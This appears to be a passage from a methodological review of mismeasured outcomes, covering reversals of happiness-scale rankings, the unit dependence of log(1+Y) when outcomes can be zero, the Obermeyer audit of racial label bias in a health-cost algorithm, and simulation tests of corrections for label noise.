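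c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²) ≈ −0.22

At this value, each unit of h adds about 20 per cent less happiness than the unit below it. If the increments shrink any faster, B ranks higher. When the group with the lower mean has the larger variance, the scale e^(ch) with a positive c reverses the ranking by making each unit add more happiness than the one below it.

Such a reversal is possible unless the variances are exactly equal. This way of ranking the groups therefore assumes equal variances, which a statistical test may fail to reject but cannot confirm.

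### Nine findings about happiness

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (Bond and Lang, 2018), a companion working paper, reanalyses nine findings: the Easterlin paradox, the U-shaped relationship between happiness and age, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, rankings of countries, the effect of an American programme that helped families move to better neighbourhoods, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the decline in women's happiness. The groups did not meet the conditions for a ranking without distributional assumptions in any of the nine cases. Bond and Lang rejected equal variances throughout and could reverse every finding with a transformation of the kind just described.

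Some of the transformations are much more extreme than others. The Easterlin paradox is the observation that people in richer households are happier, but average happiness does not rise as a country gets richer. Under the normal model, both the mean and the spread of happiness in American data from 1973 to 2006 fell slightly as national income rose. The relationship between income and average happiness disappears when c is about −0.68, which makes each unit of h count about half as much as the one below. It becomes positive and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level when c reaches −2.25, which makes each unit count about a tenth as much as the one below.

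Bond and Lang defend skewed scales by pointing out that other economic quantities are skewed. In the United States, mean income lies at the 74th percentile of incomes and mean wealth at the 80th, so they see no reason to assume that happiness is symmetric. They argue that a researcher would struggle to show that a skewed scale is less valid than the normal one, but they don't claim that any particular skewed scale is right.

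Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the same reporting function. This is impossible with three answers, because the data could look the same whether men are happier than women or have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. Surveys with four or more answers allow a test, and they rejected a common reporting function every time. The test assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution or a transformation of one, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong.

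### When relabelling can reverse a coefficient

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply with a simple test. Split the answers at each possible dividing line, and run a separate regression for each split with the outcome equal to 1 for people above the line and 0 for the rest. If d_k is the step in the score at line k and β_k is the predictor's coefficient in that regression, the coefficient on the full scale is

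β = d₁β₁ + d₂β₂ + … 

Every step is positive, so if all the β_k have the same sign, β has that sign too, whatever the scores. If the signs differ, some set of scores will reverse the sign of β.

In the Easterlin data, which have three answers, an increase of one in the logarithm of national income goes with a 2.5-point rise in the percentage of people above "not too happy" and a 5.4-point fall in the percentage above "pretty happy". If the steps between answers are equal, the income coefficient is about −0.028, which is not statistically significant. It becomes positive if the lower step is more than 2.11 times the upper one, but even with an upper step of zero it reaches only 0.025, which is also not significant (p = 0.13). When Kaiser and Vendrik added a time trend to the equation, the coefficient became significantly positive and no relabelling could reverse its sign, although it may then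 partly reflect booms and recessions. The finding was therefore at least as sensitive to the choice of predictors as to the scale.

Bond and Lang could reverse every result because a normal distribution has no end, so with unequal variances there is always some extreme level of happiness at which the predictor's effect changes sign. A strong enough transformation gives that level most of the weight. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when every observed share moves in the same direction. This is a fair objection to treating the reversals as likely, but the original results remain unproven, as Bond and Lang found, because the survey answers do not show how happiness is distributed within the top and bottom categories.

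In 2023, Liu and Netzer proposed using response times to get this missing information. People tend to answer faster when their happiness is far from the boundary between two answers, so response times help show how happiness is distributed among people who give the same answer. According to *Time is Knowledge* (2024), researchers can use response times to test for dominance instead of assuming it.

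Kaiser and Vendrik also question the scales themselves. On an 11-point scale, the transformation e^(ch) with c = 1 makes the top step about 8,000 times as large as the bottom one. They consider a c beyond 1 or −1 implausible, and they applied this limit to 557,999 observations from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the survey in Thurow's study of earnings. These are the results when they controlled for lasting differences between people and for other characteristics:

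| Predictor | Coefficient on life satisfaction (0–10) | Relabelling needed to reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log household income | 0.296 | Impossible |
| Unemployed | −0.638 | Impossible |
| Married | 0.168 | Impossible |
| Disability | −0.306 | c = 2.53 |
| Children in the household | 0.008 | c = 0.13 |

Only the coefficient for children changes sign on a scale close to linear, and it was already practically zero. With Bond and Lang's method, the signs for all five predictors could reverse, but after Kaiser and Vendrik adjusted for the different units, each reversal required a c above 1.

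The limit of 1 is a judgment, and they are less confident about short scales. By comparing the three-answer American survey with a ten-point one, they estimated that the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is about 0.62 times the step below it. Reversing the sign in the Easterlin data would require a ratio of 0.47, which they concede may be plausible.

### How people space the answers

The dispute therefore depends on how people use response scales, which reanalysis cannot show. Kaiser and Lepinteur collected direct evidence in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025; latest version June 2026). In April 2026, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to move a set of sliders, one for each number, until the distances between the sliders matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started at random positions to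 avoid suggesting equal spacing.

Kaiser and Lepinteur summarize the results with an index, C, which is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. With three possible answers, C is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum, so the scores 0, 1, 3 have a C of 1/3.

The average in their preferred analysis was 0.174 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36 per cent of respondents said they wanted exactly equal steps, and very few had a C above 0.5. Unevenness was almost unrelated to respondents' characteristics.

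The slider task is demanding, and random starting positions alone produce an average C of about 0.3, so careless respondents would push the estimate up. Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected for this and also tried other methods. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated their actual height, which gave a C of about 0.14. In another, they told a random half of the sample to treat the scale as linear, and comparing that half's answers with everyone else's gave a C of 0.12. Each method has a weakness. People may use numbers differently for height than for happiness, and the slider task measures how people describe their use of the scale, which may differ from how they used it. The agreement between methods is still good evidence against extreme scales, at least for questions with 11 answer options.

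Differences in satisfaction among people who give the same answer also appear to have little effect on regression results. When Kaiser and Lepinteur measured life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and the usual discrete one, the regression coefficients were nearly identical.

They then recomputed 28,522 coefficients from 73 papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. For about 60 per cent of the coefficients, some increasing scale could reverse the sign. This share fell to about 25 per cent when C was limited to 0.15–0.20, the range of their survey averages. Of these coefficients, 81 per cent belong to control variables that the papers did not print. Scales in the plausible range reversed almost none of the coefficients that the papers discussed and that were significant at the 5 per cent level.

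A coefficient counts as reversible if any spacing with that much unevenness changes its sign, so the 25 per cent is the share of results that could be wrong. Reversing the Easterlin coefficient requires a C of about 0.36 on the same index. This is outside the plausible range for a question with 11 answers, but Kaiser and Vendrik's estimate for the three-answer question already implies a C of about 0.23.

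Changing the scale removes statistical significance more easily than it reverses an estimate's sign. About 95 per cent of the estimates that were significant at the 0.1 per cent level stayed significant at the 5 per cent level on every increasing scale, but estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost significance on some scales, even plausible ones.

### Trade-offs depend more on the scale than signs do

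Governments often want to know how large one effect is relative to another. Dividing the coefficient for unemployment by the coefficient for income shows how much extra income would compensate someone for losing a job. With equal steps on the German scale, Kaiser and Vendrik get about €146,000 for a person with average household income. The figure is €93,000 if each step is 1.5 times the one below, and €274,000 if each step is the one below divided by 1.5. They regard both of these unequal scales as possibly plausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur also find that this trade-off varies substantially in the published literature.

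Breunig and Martin show that an unknown reporting function does not change the ratio of two effects, provided that the disturbance in the true outcome is independent of the predictors. Under that condition, the ratio of the unemployment coefficient to the income coefficient should be about the same at every dividing line. In the German data, it ranges from about 1.1 to 4.3 in absolute value, so the condition probably fails. The relative importance of unemployment and income differs between satisfied and dissatisfied people, and the scale determines how much weight each group gets.

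### Outcomes that can be zero

Earnings have a clear unit, but they are often zero. Economists like to estimate effects on the logarithm of an outcome Y because a small change in the logarithm is approximately a percentage change. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and people without a job have zero earnings. Two common solutions are log(1 + Y) and the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(Y + √(1 + Y²)), which are both defined at zero and behave like the logarithm when Y is large.

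Suppose a training programme raises Y from zero to $1,000 for 10 per cent of people and changes nothing for the rest. The average effect on log(1 + Y) is 0.10 × log(1 + Y₁), where Y₁ is $1,000 expressed in the units of Y.

| Unit of earnings | Value of $1,000 | Average effect on log(1 + Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 1 | 0.069 |
| Dollars | 1,000 | 0.691 |
| Cents | 100,000 | 1.151 |

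Read as percentages, these numbers suggest an effect of about 7, 69 or more than 100 per cent for the same programme and the same people. An analyst who wanted an estimate of exactly 0.5 could get it by measuring earnings in units of about $6.78.

Chen and Roth (2023), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that this holds in general. Take any continuous, increasing function that exists at zero and whose ratio to log(Y) approaches 1 as Y grows. If the treatment changes the share of people with a zero outcome, then a suitable choice of units gives an average effect of any positive size. (Technically, the average size of the logarithm among people with positive outcomes must also be finite.)

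Multiplying all outcomes by a large number a shows why. For someone with positive earnings either way, both logarithms rise by log(a), so their difference stays the same. For someone whom the treatment moves from zero, only the logarithm of the treated outcome rises. The average effect therefore grows by about log(a) times the change in the share of people with positive outcomes (the extensive margin). Going from dollars to cents in the example adds log(100) × 0.10, or 0.46. As a shrinks toward zero, every outcome approaches zero and the effect vanishes. Because the effect changes continuously with a, it can be given any size by choosing a.

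No other treatment of zero avoids the problem. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) shows that no value for log(0) is consistent with a change of units. Multiplying an outcome by *a* must add log(*a*) to its logarithm, but zero times *a* is still zero, so log(0) would have to equal log(0) + log(*a*).

Two common precautions don't help. Some researchers replace log(1 + Y) with log(c + Y) and try several values of c, but this is equivalent to changing the units, so the check mostly measures the extensive margin. Others choose units that make the positive values large, to bring the function closer to a logarithm, but this gives the extensive margin even more weight.

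### Ten papers with the outcome multiplied by 100

Chen and Roth searched the *American Economic Review* for papers since 2018 that estimated effects on the inverse hyperbolic sine of an outcome. They found 17, of which 10 had public data that allowed replication. For each of those 10, they took the first relevant estimate and repeated the original procedure with the outcome multiplied by 100, as if converting dollars to cents.

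Five of the ten estimates changed by more than 100 per cent. Only three changed by less than 10 per cent, and in those the treatment had little or no effect on the extensive margin. The changes closely followed the formula. In a randomized trial by Carranza and colleagues, the treatment raised the share of people with a positive outcome by 5.5 percentage points. The estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453, an increase of 0.252, and the formula predicts log(100) × 0.055 = 0.253. Results with log(1 + Y) were similar.

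The estimates that change with the currency unit can't be read as percentage effects, because a percentage doesn't depend on that unit. The recalculation doesn't show that the new units are more correct than the original ones, and ten estimates from one journal can't show how common the problem is across economics.

### Choosing which effect to estimate

Chen and Roth prove that when outcomes can be zero, no effect can at once be an average of individual effects, not depend on the units, and be calculated from the data without assumptions about how effects vary between people. An analyst has to give up one of these properties, and the best choice depends on the question.

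Researchers can express an effect as a percentage by dividing the average effect in dollars by the average outcome without treatment. If average earnings without the programme are $2,000, an average gain of $100 is 5 per cent, whatever unit earnings are measured in. Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithm, can often estimate this percentage. It is not an average of individual percentage changes, and high earners can dominate it. One person who gains $100,000 counts as much as a hundred people who go from nothing to $1,000.

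An analyst who cares more about gains to the poor can state how much a move out of zero income is worth. With a log-like function, the choice of units sets that value implicitly. When income is in thousands of dollars, log(1 + Y) counts a move from zero to $1,000 as much as doubling a large income. When income is in dollars, the same move counts as much as multiplying a large income by 1,001, and in cents by 100,001, which few researchers would defend if they had to state these values explicitly.

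The remaining option is to estimate the two margins separately. In the example, the programme brings 10 per cent of people into work and has no effect on those who would have worked anyway, but in real data nobody knows which of the treated workers would otherwise have earned nothing. Suppose 50 per cent of the control group and 60 per cent of the treated group have positive earnings, and the treatment puts nobody out of work. Then a sixth of the treated workers are working only because of the treatment. Dropping the highest-earning sixth gives the lowest possible average for the others, and dropping the lowest-earning sixth gives the highest. Comparing each average with the average earnings of the control group's workers gives a range for the effect on people who would have worked either way.

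These options all treat a zero as a true zero. Chen and Roth note that a zero may instead reflect measurement error, as when a productive researcher happens to publish nothing in a given year. If the outcome of interest is productivity, which is never zero, the analyst needs a model of how productivity turns into publications.

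## Audits of health-care prediction algorithms

Hospital data contain several measures of the same patient's health, such as diagnoses, test results and bills, so researchers can train an algorithm on one measure and check its predictions against the others. Rescoring a happiness survey doesn't provide this kind of check, because it only changes the numbers attached to one set of answers.

### What a recorded stroke requires

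In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) fitted a logistic regression to records of 177,825 emergency-department visits to predict which patients would have a stroke. An earlier stroke was among the strongest predictors, as expected, but so were accidental injury, colon cancer screening and sinusitis, which have no obvious biological link to stroke.

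Mullainathan and Obermeyer's explanation is that a stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor diagnoses it. Leaving false diagnoses aside, the probability of a recorded stroke is

P(recorded stroke | x) = P(stroke | x) × P(seeks care | stroke, x) × P(diagnosis | seeks care, stroke, x)

Suppose 2 per cent of the people in each of two groups have a stroke. In the first group, 90 per cent of stroke patients seek care and doctors diagnose 90 per cent of those who do, so 1.62 per cent of the group have a recorded stroke. In the second group, 60 per cent seek care and doctors diagnose 80 per cent of those who do, so only 0.96 per cent have a recorded stroke. The first group's stroke rate therefore appears almost 70 per cent higher. People who see a doctor about their sinuses or attend screening probably resemble the first group, so these behaviours can help predict recorded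 strokes even if they are unrelated to actually having a stroke.

The reasoning resembles using a predictor known to have no effect on the true outcome, but the evidence is weaker than with randomly assigned interviewers, because older people have more screening and more strokes, and a neck injury can cause a stroke. The combination of several unrelated signs of contact with doctors makes the explanation persuasive.

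If a hospital offered preventive care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, it would favour people who already use a lot of care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) treats the stroke case as a problem with the model's design, and the cost algorithm described below as a problem with its label. But the stroke label is also at fault, because some strokes are missing from the records. Removing sinusitis and screening from the predictors would not add those strokes, and the model could still rely on other signs of frequent doctor visits.

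### An algorithm that ranked patients by cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that hospitals across the United States were using to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

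Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's predictions, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, the outcome it was trained on and the patients' later health. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its care-management programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them.

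| | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | +26% |
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | +3% |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | +4% |

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, although their costs were about the same. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent, respectively.

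The algorithm is close to calibrated by race for cost, meaning that patients with the same score go on to have about the same average cost whatever their race. It is not calibrated for illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive.

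Better prediction would not help. If hospitals spent $2,000 per condition on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients, a perfectly accurate prediction of $6,000 would mean three conditions for a White patient and four for a Black patient. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term label bias for cases like this, where the relationship between a proxy and the outcome of interest differs systematically between groups.

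Black patients had 58 per cent more active conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more on average. Comparing average costs alone would not have revealed the problem, and the higher spending on Black patients could have looked like generous treatment.

### How many more Black patients would qualify

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the gap in illness between Black and White patients with equal scores. They replaced White patients just above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

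The figure of 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation that gave vacated places only to Black patients, although some White patients below the threshold were probably also sicker than those who lost their places. The simulation also used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which a hospital cannot know in advance. It therefore does not show what share of the group would be Black if everyone were ranked by predicted illness. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent of its highest-risk group were Black.

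### Three outcomes with the same predictors

That model was one of three that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to test how much the choice of outcome matters. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three used the same method and the same kinds of predictors, excluding race. The researchers trained them on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

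The table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

| Outcome used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

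Changing the outcome from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share. The predictors and method stayed the same, so the change must come from the outcome. The same method may fit some outcomes better than others, so form error and estimation error may differ across the three models. But each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, which suggests that all three fit their own outcomes reasonably well.

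Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar across outcomes. This description fits avoidable costs, whose share fell only from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent when the training outcome changed from total cost to chronic conditions. It fits the other outcomes less well, because the same change raised the share of chronic conditions by 41 per cent and lowered the share of total costs by 27 per cent, relative to their starting levels. A hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients would therefore do worse with the model trained on chronic conditions.

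*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of predictors in the same kind of programme. An extra predictor normally helps if there is enough data, but it can do harm when the model is trained on a proxy for the outcome of interest. Suppose people who live far from a hospital have the same needs as everyone else but incur lower costs. Adding distance to the model will improve its predictions of cost but lower the scores of people who live far away and need just as much care.

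### Whether doctors corrected the scores

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, so they could in principle have made up for the algorithm's error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing the same number of patients at random at each level of the score would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have made it 26.9 per cent.

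Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even this is uncertain. Enrolment covered 1.3 per cent of the sample, or about 1,300 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient observed for one year), so a difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. They report a p-value of 0.83.

### Checking a proxy against other measures

The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues resembles the approach that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological tests, which is to check whether a measure is related to other measures as the concept implies. Obermeyer and colleagues could not subtract health needs from cost, because the hospital had no perfect measure of those needs.

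Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. Cost agrees fairly well with measures of illness, because sicker patients usually cost more. But the correlation across all patients can be high even when costs differ between equally sick groups. If every Black patient's recorded cost were a quarter lower than that of an equally sick White patient, cost would still rise with illness in each group, and the overall correlation could be high. An auditor therefore also needs to compare the average cost of equally sick people in different groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the $1,801 gap this way.

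Discriminant validity means that a measure is not strongly related to things that the concept excludes. A patient's need for care does not depend on whether they can get to a clinic or trust their doctor. The racial gap in cost at equal levels of illness is evidence that cost partly measures these things. The comparison has to hold illness constant because even a good measure of need would differ by race if one group were sicker. In the stroke study, the link between recorded strokes and cancer screening similarly suggests that recorded strokes partly measure how much patients use care.

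Predictive validity is a measure's ability to predict later outcomes that the concept being measured should affect. People with greater health needs should have more emergencies in the following year, and the model trained on total cost finds many of the patients with high avoidable costs. However, two groups with the same predicted need should also have similar health later, and the groups in this case did not.

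The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Because the evaluation used the same proxy as the algorithm, it could not have detected the illness gap.

### Outcomes missing for untested patients

Cost is a poor measure of need, but it is available for every patient in the sample. Some other outcomes are available only for people whom a doctor chose to test or treat, which is the selective labels problem. Mullainathan's *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy* lists this problem among the common reasons predictions mislead health-care decisions.

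Suppose 10 per cent of people in each of two groups have blocked heart arteries, but doctors test fewer people in group B and choose them more selectively.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share with a blockage | 10% | 10% |
| Share tested | 20% | 5% |
| Share with a blockage among those tested | 30% | 60% |
| Share with a recorded blockage if untested people count as healthy | 6% | 3% |

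An analyst who uses only the tested patients will conclude that group B has twice the risk of group A, while one who counts untested patients as healthy will conclude the reverse. Both conclusions are wrong, even if the test is perfectly accurate. Counting untested people as healthy turns missing outcomes into mismeasured ones. The same thing happens when hospital records show no stroke for someone who never sought care.

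Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied which emergency patients doctors test for heart attacks, but test results exist only for the patients who were tested. Obermeyer puts the untested share at 98 to 99 per cent in slides on the website of MPOG (2023), a network of hospitals. The researchers trained a model on the test results and then checked what later happened to the untested patients. Of those with the highest predicted risk, 15.6 per cent went on to have a serious heart problem, a rate high enough to meet the threshold for testing in clinical guidelines. These later events are also recorded outcomes, so they could miss people who did not return to hospital.

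Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared patients across emergency-department shifts, because staff test more patients on some shifts than on others for reasons unrelated to the patients' risk. Among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing had a mortality rate 2.5 percentage points, or 32 per cent, lower. Across all patients, more testing had no statistically significant effect on health. The comparison assumes that patients on shifts with more testing do not also receive better care in other ways.

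Treatment can make even a complete and accurate record misleading. If extra nursing keeps a patient out of hospital, her records will show low costs and few emergencies. An algorithm trained on such records may give similar patients low scores, even though they would also benefit from the nursing. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, notes that decision makers usually want to know what would happen under a different course of action, which the data do not record. Guerdan and colleagues warn that such treatment effects and selective labels can interact with measurement error, so analysts may need to address them together. In the cost audit, Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

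### Whether illness is a better target

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It weights mild and severe conditions equally and includes only diagnosed ones. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 versus 4.9 a year), so doctors had fewer routine opportunities to diagnose them. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness as a result, the true gap at equal scores was larger than 26 per cent.

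Blood pressure and blood tests, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, also show that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. This agreement matters because errors in test results probably have different causes from errors in diagnoses. But doctors do not order every blood test for every patient, so selective labels could affect some of these comparisons.

Cost is the right outcome for some decisions. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to know what patients will cost, including any effect of poor access to care, so Y* is cost and the algorithm's predictions are nearly correct for both groups.

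The case for using cost to choose patients for extra care is weaker. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, because the programme aims partly to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. But they cite evidence that such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. If so, avoidable cost would be a better target even for a hospital concerned only with money. Predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

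None of the three outcomes measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. If some very sick patients already receive all the help they can use, the assumption is wrong for them, and ranking patients by a perfect measure of illness would still put them at the top.

### The manufacturer's response and later work

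After finishing the audit, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure of bias, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the predictors or the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

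This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the measured gap, but weaker evidence about how well the new scores reflect patients' needs. The new label was built partly from health predictions, and the test used a similar measure of health. Blood pressure or blood sugar would be a more independent check.

In 2020, the United States Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race and ethnicity in health-care algorithms. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, the agency also invited the public to submit information. Reviewers using the 2022 bias evaluation checklist ask whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. They need measures of health other than the target to answer this question.

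In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three outcomes using AEquity, a method based on how easily a model can learn an outcome in each group. From a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, the researchers concluded that the method could identify the least biased outcome, which could help developers who have little data. However, a model may learn a biased label equally well in both groups, so ease of learning alone cannot show which label is closest to patients' needs. Statistical corrections for a proxy label also require outside information or assumptions about its errors.

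Health researchers still treat the choice of label as a problem. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that proxy outcomes may reflect access to care rather than the burden of disease. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, also from 2026, suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could result from undertreatment. It cautions that the 2019 findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. This caution is fair for the detailed results, but the manufacturer's national data make it unlikely that the illness gap was limited to one hospital. That article also credits Obermeyer and colleagues with later developing a corrected algorithm. The 2019 paper reports a successful experiment with a new label and a plan to include the improvements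 in a future version, but this does not show that hospitals used them.

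## Simulation tests of corrections for mismeasured outcomes

Statistical corrections for a mismeasured outcome rely on outside information, such as misclassification rates or a sample of true outcomes. They are hard to check because the true outcome is normally missing, so researchers test them on data where they know the truth, either simulated data or real outcomes to which they have added errors. These tests show how well a correction works for the kind of error the researcher chose, and researchers who propose a correction often choose the kind it assumes. The tests cannot show whether errors in hospital bills or arrest records arise in the same way.

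### Reweighting the training loss

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against one label, such as the square of the gap between them. An analyst trains a model by seeking the lowest average loss. If the labels are yes or no and the misclassification rates a0 and a1 are known, the analyst can change the loss to correct for the wrong labels.

For a given prediction, let L₁ be the loss if the label is yes and L₀ the loss if it is no. The analyst needs two replacement losses, C₁ for a recorded yes and C₀ for a recorded no, that on average equal the loss from the true label. Since a1 is the chance that a true yes appears as a no, and a0 the chance that a true no appears as a yes, the replacements must satisfy

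(1 − a1)C₁ + a1C₀ = L₁

a0C₁ + (1 − a0)C₀ = L₀

Solving the two equations gives

C₁ = [(1 − a0)L₁ − a1L₀] / (1 − a0 − a1)

C₀ = [(1 − a1)L₀ − a0L₁] / (1 − a0 − a1)

With squared loss, a prediction of 0.8 gives an L₁ of 0.04 and an L₀ of 0.64. If a0 is 0.1 and a1 is 0.3, C₁ is −0.26 and C₀ is 0.74. For a true yes, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, which equals L₁. The corrected loss can be negative for a single record, but its average over many records matches the true loss.

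Natarajan and colleagues introduced this method in 2013. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, extended it to decisions that affect both the true outcome and the recorded outcome. They reanalysed data on the health-care cost algorithm, treating high cost as a sign of high medical need. Among patients outside the care programme, a0 was 0.37 and a1 was 0.39, compared with 0.64 and 0.13 among enrolled patients. Closer supervision could explain the difference, because it leads to more spending on patients with the same need. Enrolled patients may also be sicker in ways that a yes-or-no measure of need does not capture.

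The method uses separate misclassification rates for treated and untreated people. It also gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be in their group, so that each group resembles the whole population. The method requires data on everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and it assumes that the misclassification rates do not vary with the predictors within each group.

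If the rates are unknown, the analyst can estimate them from two "anchors", which are points where the true probability is known. The floor a0 and the ceiling 1 − a1 serve as anchors if some people have no chance of being a true yes and others are certain to be one. The overall share of true yeses, perhaps from a separate medical study, can replace either anchor. For example, if a0 is 0.1, half of the population are true yeses and 40 per cent are recorded as yeses, then 0.40 = 0.1 + (0.9 − a1) × 0.5, so a1 is 0.3.

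### Tests with planted label errors

Guerdan and colleagues first generated artificial data with known probabilities and flipped the labels of untreated people at chosen rates. The table shows how often each model correctly classified the true outcome without treatment, averaged over ten runs with 60,000 observations. All four models take the treatment into account.

| a0, a1 | No error correction | Corrected, estimated rates | Corrected, true rates | Trained on true outcomes |
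|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4 | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 68.2% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 67.8% | 68.4% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.4, 0 | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

With the true rates, the correction helped whenever a0 and a1 differed. With estimated rates, it helped clearly only when all the errors went in one direction, and it did much worse than no correction when the two rates were equal. The assumptions about the anchors held exactly in this simulation, so they do not explain the poor results. The estimated rates came from the lowest and highest points of a fitted curve, which are sensitive to noise.

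The uncorrected model did well with equal error rates because the recorded probability is then 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the true probability, and this exceeds one half exactly when p does. This leaves the classifications unaffected, but the predicted probabilities are still wrong. A person with a true probability of 0.9 would get a prediction of 0.74, which matters if a hospital acts on the probability itself.

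The second set of tests used real data with artificial errors. One dataset covered 12,994 people in a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, with a new chronic condition as the outcome. The other covered a job-retraining programme, with unemployment as the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues flipped outcomes in the untreated group and then estimated the average effect of treatment. When given the true misclassification rates, the corrected model did about as well as one trained on the original outcomes, while the uncorrected model was highly sensitive to the errors.

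The corrected model did poorly when it estimated the error rates by assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the Oregon data, the highest estimated probability of the outcome without treatment was about 0.85. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, a person with that probability would have a 0.61 chance of being recorded as having the outcome, so the method would estimate a1 as 0.39 instead of 0.30. The method did well when it used the true overall rate of the outcome and assumed that some people had no risk. An analyst with only the flawed labels could not have checked which assumption was right.

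Two models that ignored treatment also did well on the Oregon data, but only because they predict almost no treatment effect and the true effect was 1.5 percentage points. They did poorly on the job-training data, where the effect was −7.7 points, which shows that a good score on one dataset can be a coincidence.

Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that flipped labels are less realistic than natural proxies. In the Oregon data, the outcome they treated as true was itself a diagnosis, so their test did not cover illnesses that doctors missed.

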